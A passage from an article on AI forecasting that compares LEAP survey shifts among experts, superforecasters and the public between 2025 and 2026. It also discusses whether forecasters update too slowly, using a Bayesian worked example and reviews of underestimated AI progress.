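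Panelists gave a probability for each level, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the average level these implied.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% moved up by more than a level, and 11% moved down by more than a level. Large decreases were therefore almost as common as large increases, and the average rose mainly through small adjustments.

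The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025, but by spring 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century" too. The gap between the two groups' averages fell from 0.36 to 0.17.

The question was about AI's effect on society, not about when AI will do a researcher's job. A panelist who expected laws and habits to delay the effects until after 2040 could move their date for automated research ten years earlier without changing this answer. Still, a typical expert's view of AI's importance barely changed over roughly the same months in which people who publish AI forecasts moved their dates later and then earlier again.

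### Do forecasters update too slowly?

According to FutureSearch's article, good Bayesians, people who revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability, shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update. If they expect to move a forecast earlier next month, they should move it now. By that standard, forecasters who keep moving to earlier dates seem to be failing to learn from their past mistakes.

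The rule applies to the average of future changes, not to how often they go each way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will be able to replace AI researchers by 2032. They think there is an 80% chance that next month's news will raise this to 45%, and a 20% chance that it will lower it to 20%. The average is still 40% (0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 20), so they are forecasting consistently, even though they expect to move up four times out of five. We should often see a run of small moves in one direction from such a person. The rule also applies to the probability of a fixed event, but a median date can predictably drift later, as the example of the single breakthrough shows.

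Hindsight makes the pattern even harder to judge. If AI can replace researchers by 2032, everyone who gave that less than a 100% chance will have had to raise their forecast, including people who reacted perfectly to every piece of news. We can't distinguish these people from those who reacted too slowly by looking at one milestone.

The forecasts didn't all move in one direction. A Metaculus user looking back in February 2025 would have seen the median move earlier for more than two years. If they had concluded that the crowd was updating too slowly and forecast 2028 instead of 2030, the median would have moved away from their forecast over the next eight months. Extrapolating from past updates makes sense only if those updates were too small, and the median's history can't show whether they were.

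Forecasts of test results are better evidence, because they can be checked many times. Experts and superforecasters have repeatedly set theirs too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This conclusion supports Todd's side of the debate, since Todd had argued in a March 2025 article that general AI might well arrive by 2030. But Todd also says that article's projections for 2026 were too slow.

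This could explain why superforecasters' average in LEAP rose almost twice as much as experts'. Superforecasters had underestimated progress by more, so they had more to correct, and their forecasts may still be too low.

Researchers also seem to have reacted slowly to results already published in their own field. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the 2022 ESPAI respondents didn't expect AI to be able to write simple Python code until around 2027. Yet AlphaCode had already matched the median human in programming contests, which involve much harder problems. In 2023, respondents moved the date to 2025, although AI could arguably already do the task. A researcher who works on image recognition, for example, may not have read about AlphaCode but later tried ChatGPT. If many respondents were in that position, part of the 13-year fall in the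 HLMI date was a delayed reaction to progress made before the 2022 survey.

LEAP could eventually test directly for slow updating. Each panelist has answered the question about AI's impact twice, and a third answer would give two changes per person to compare. If the people who raised their forecasts in spring 2026 tended to raise them again, their first change was too small, but if they tended to lower them, they had overreacted.
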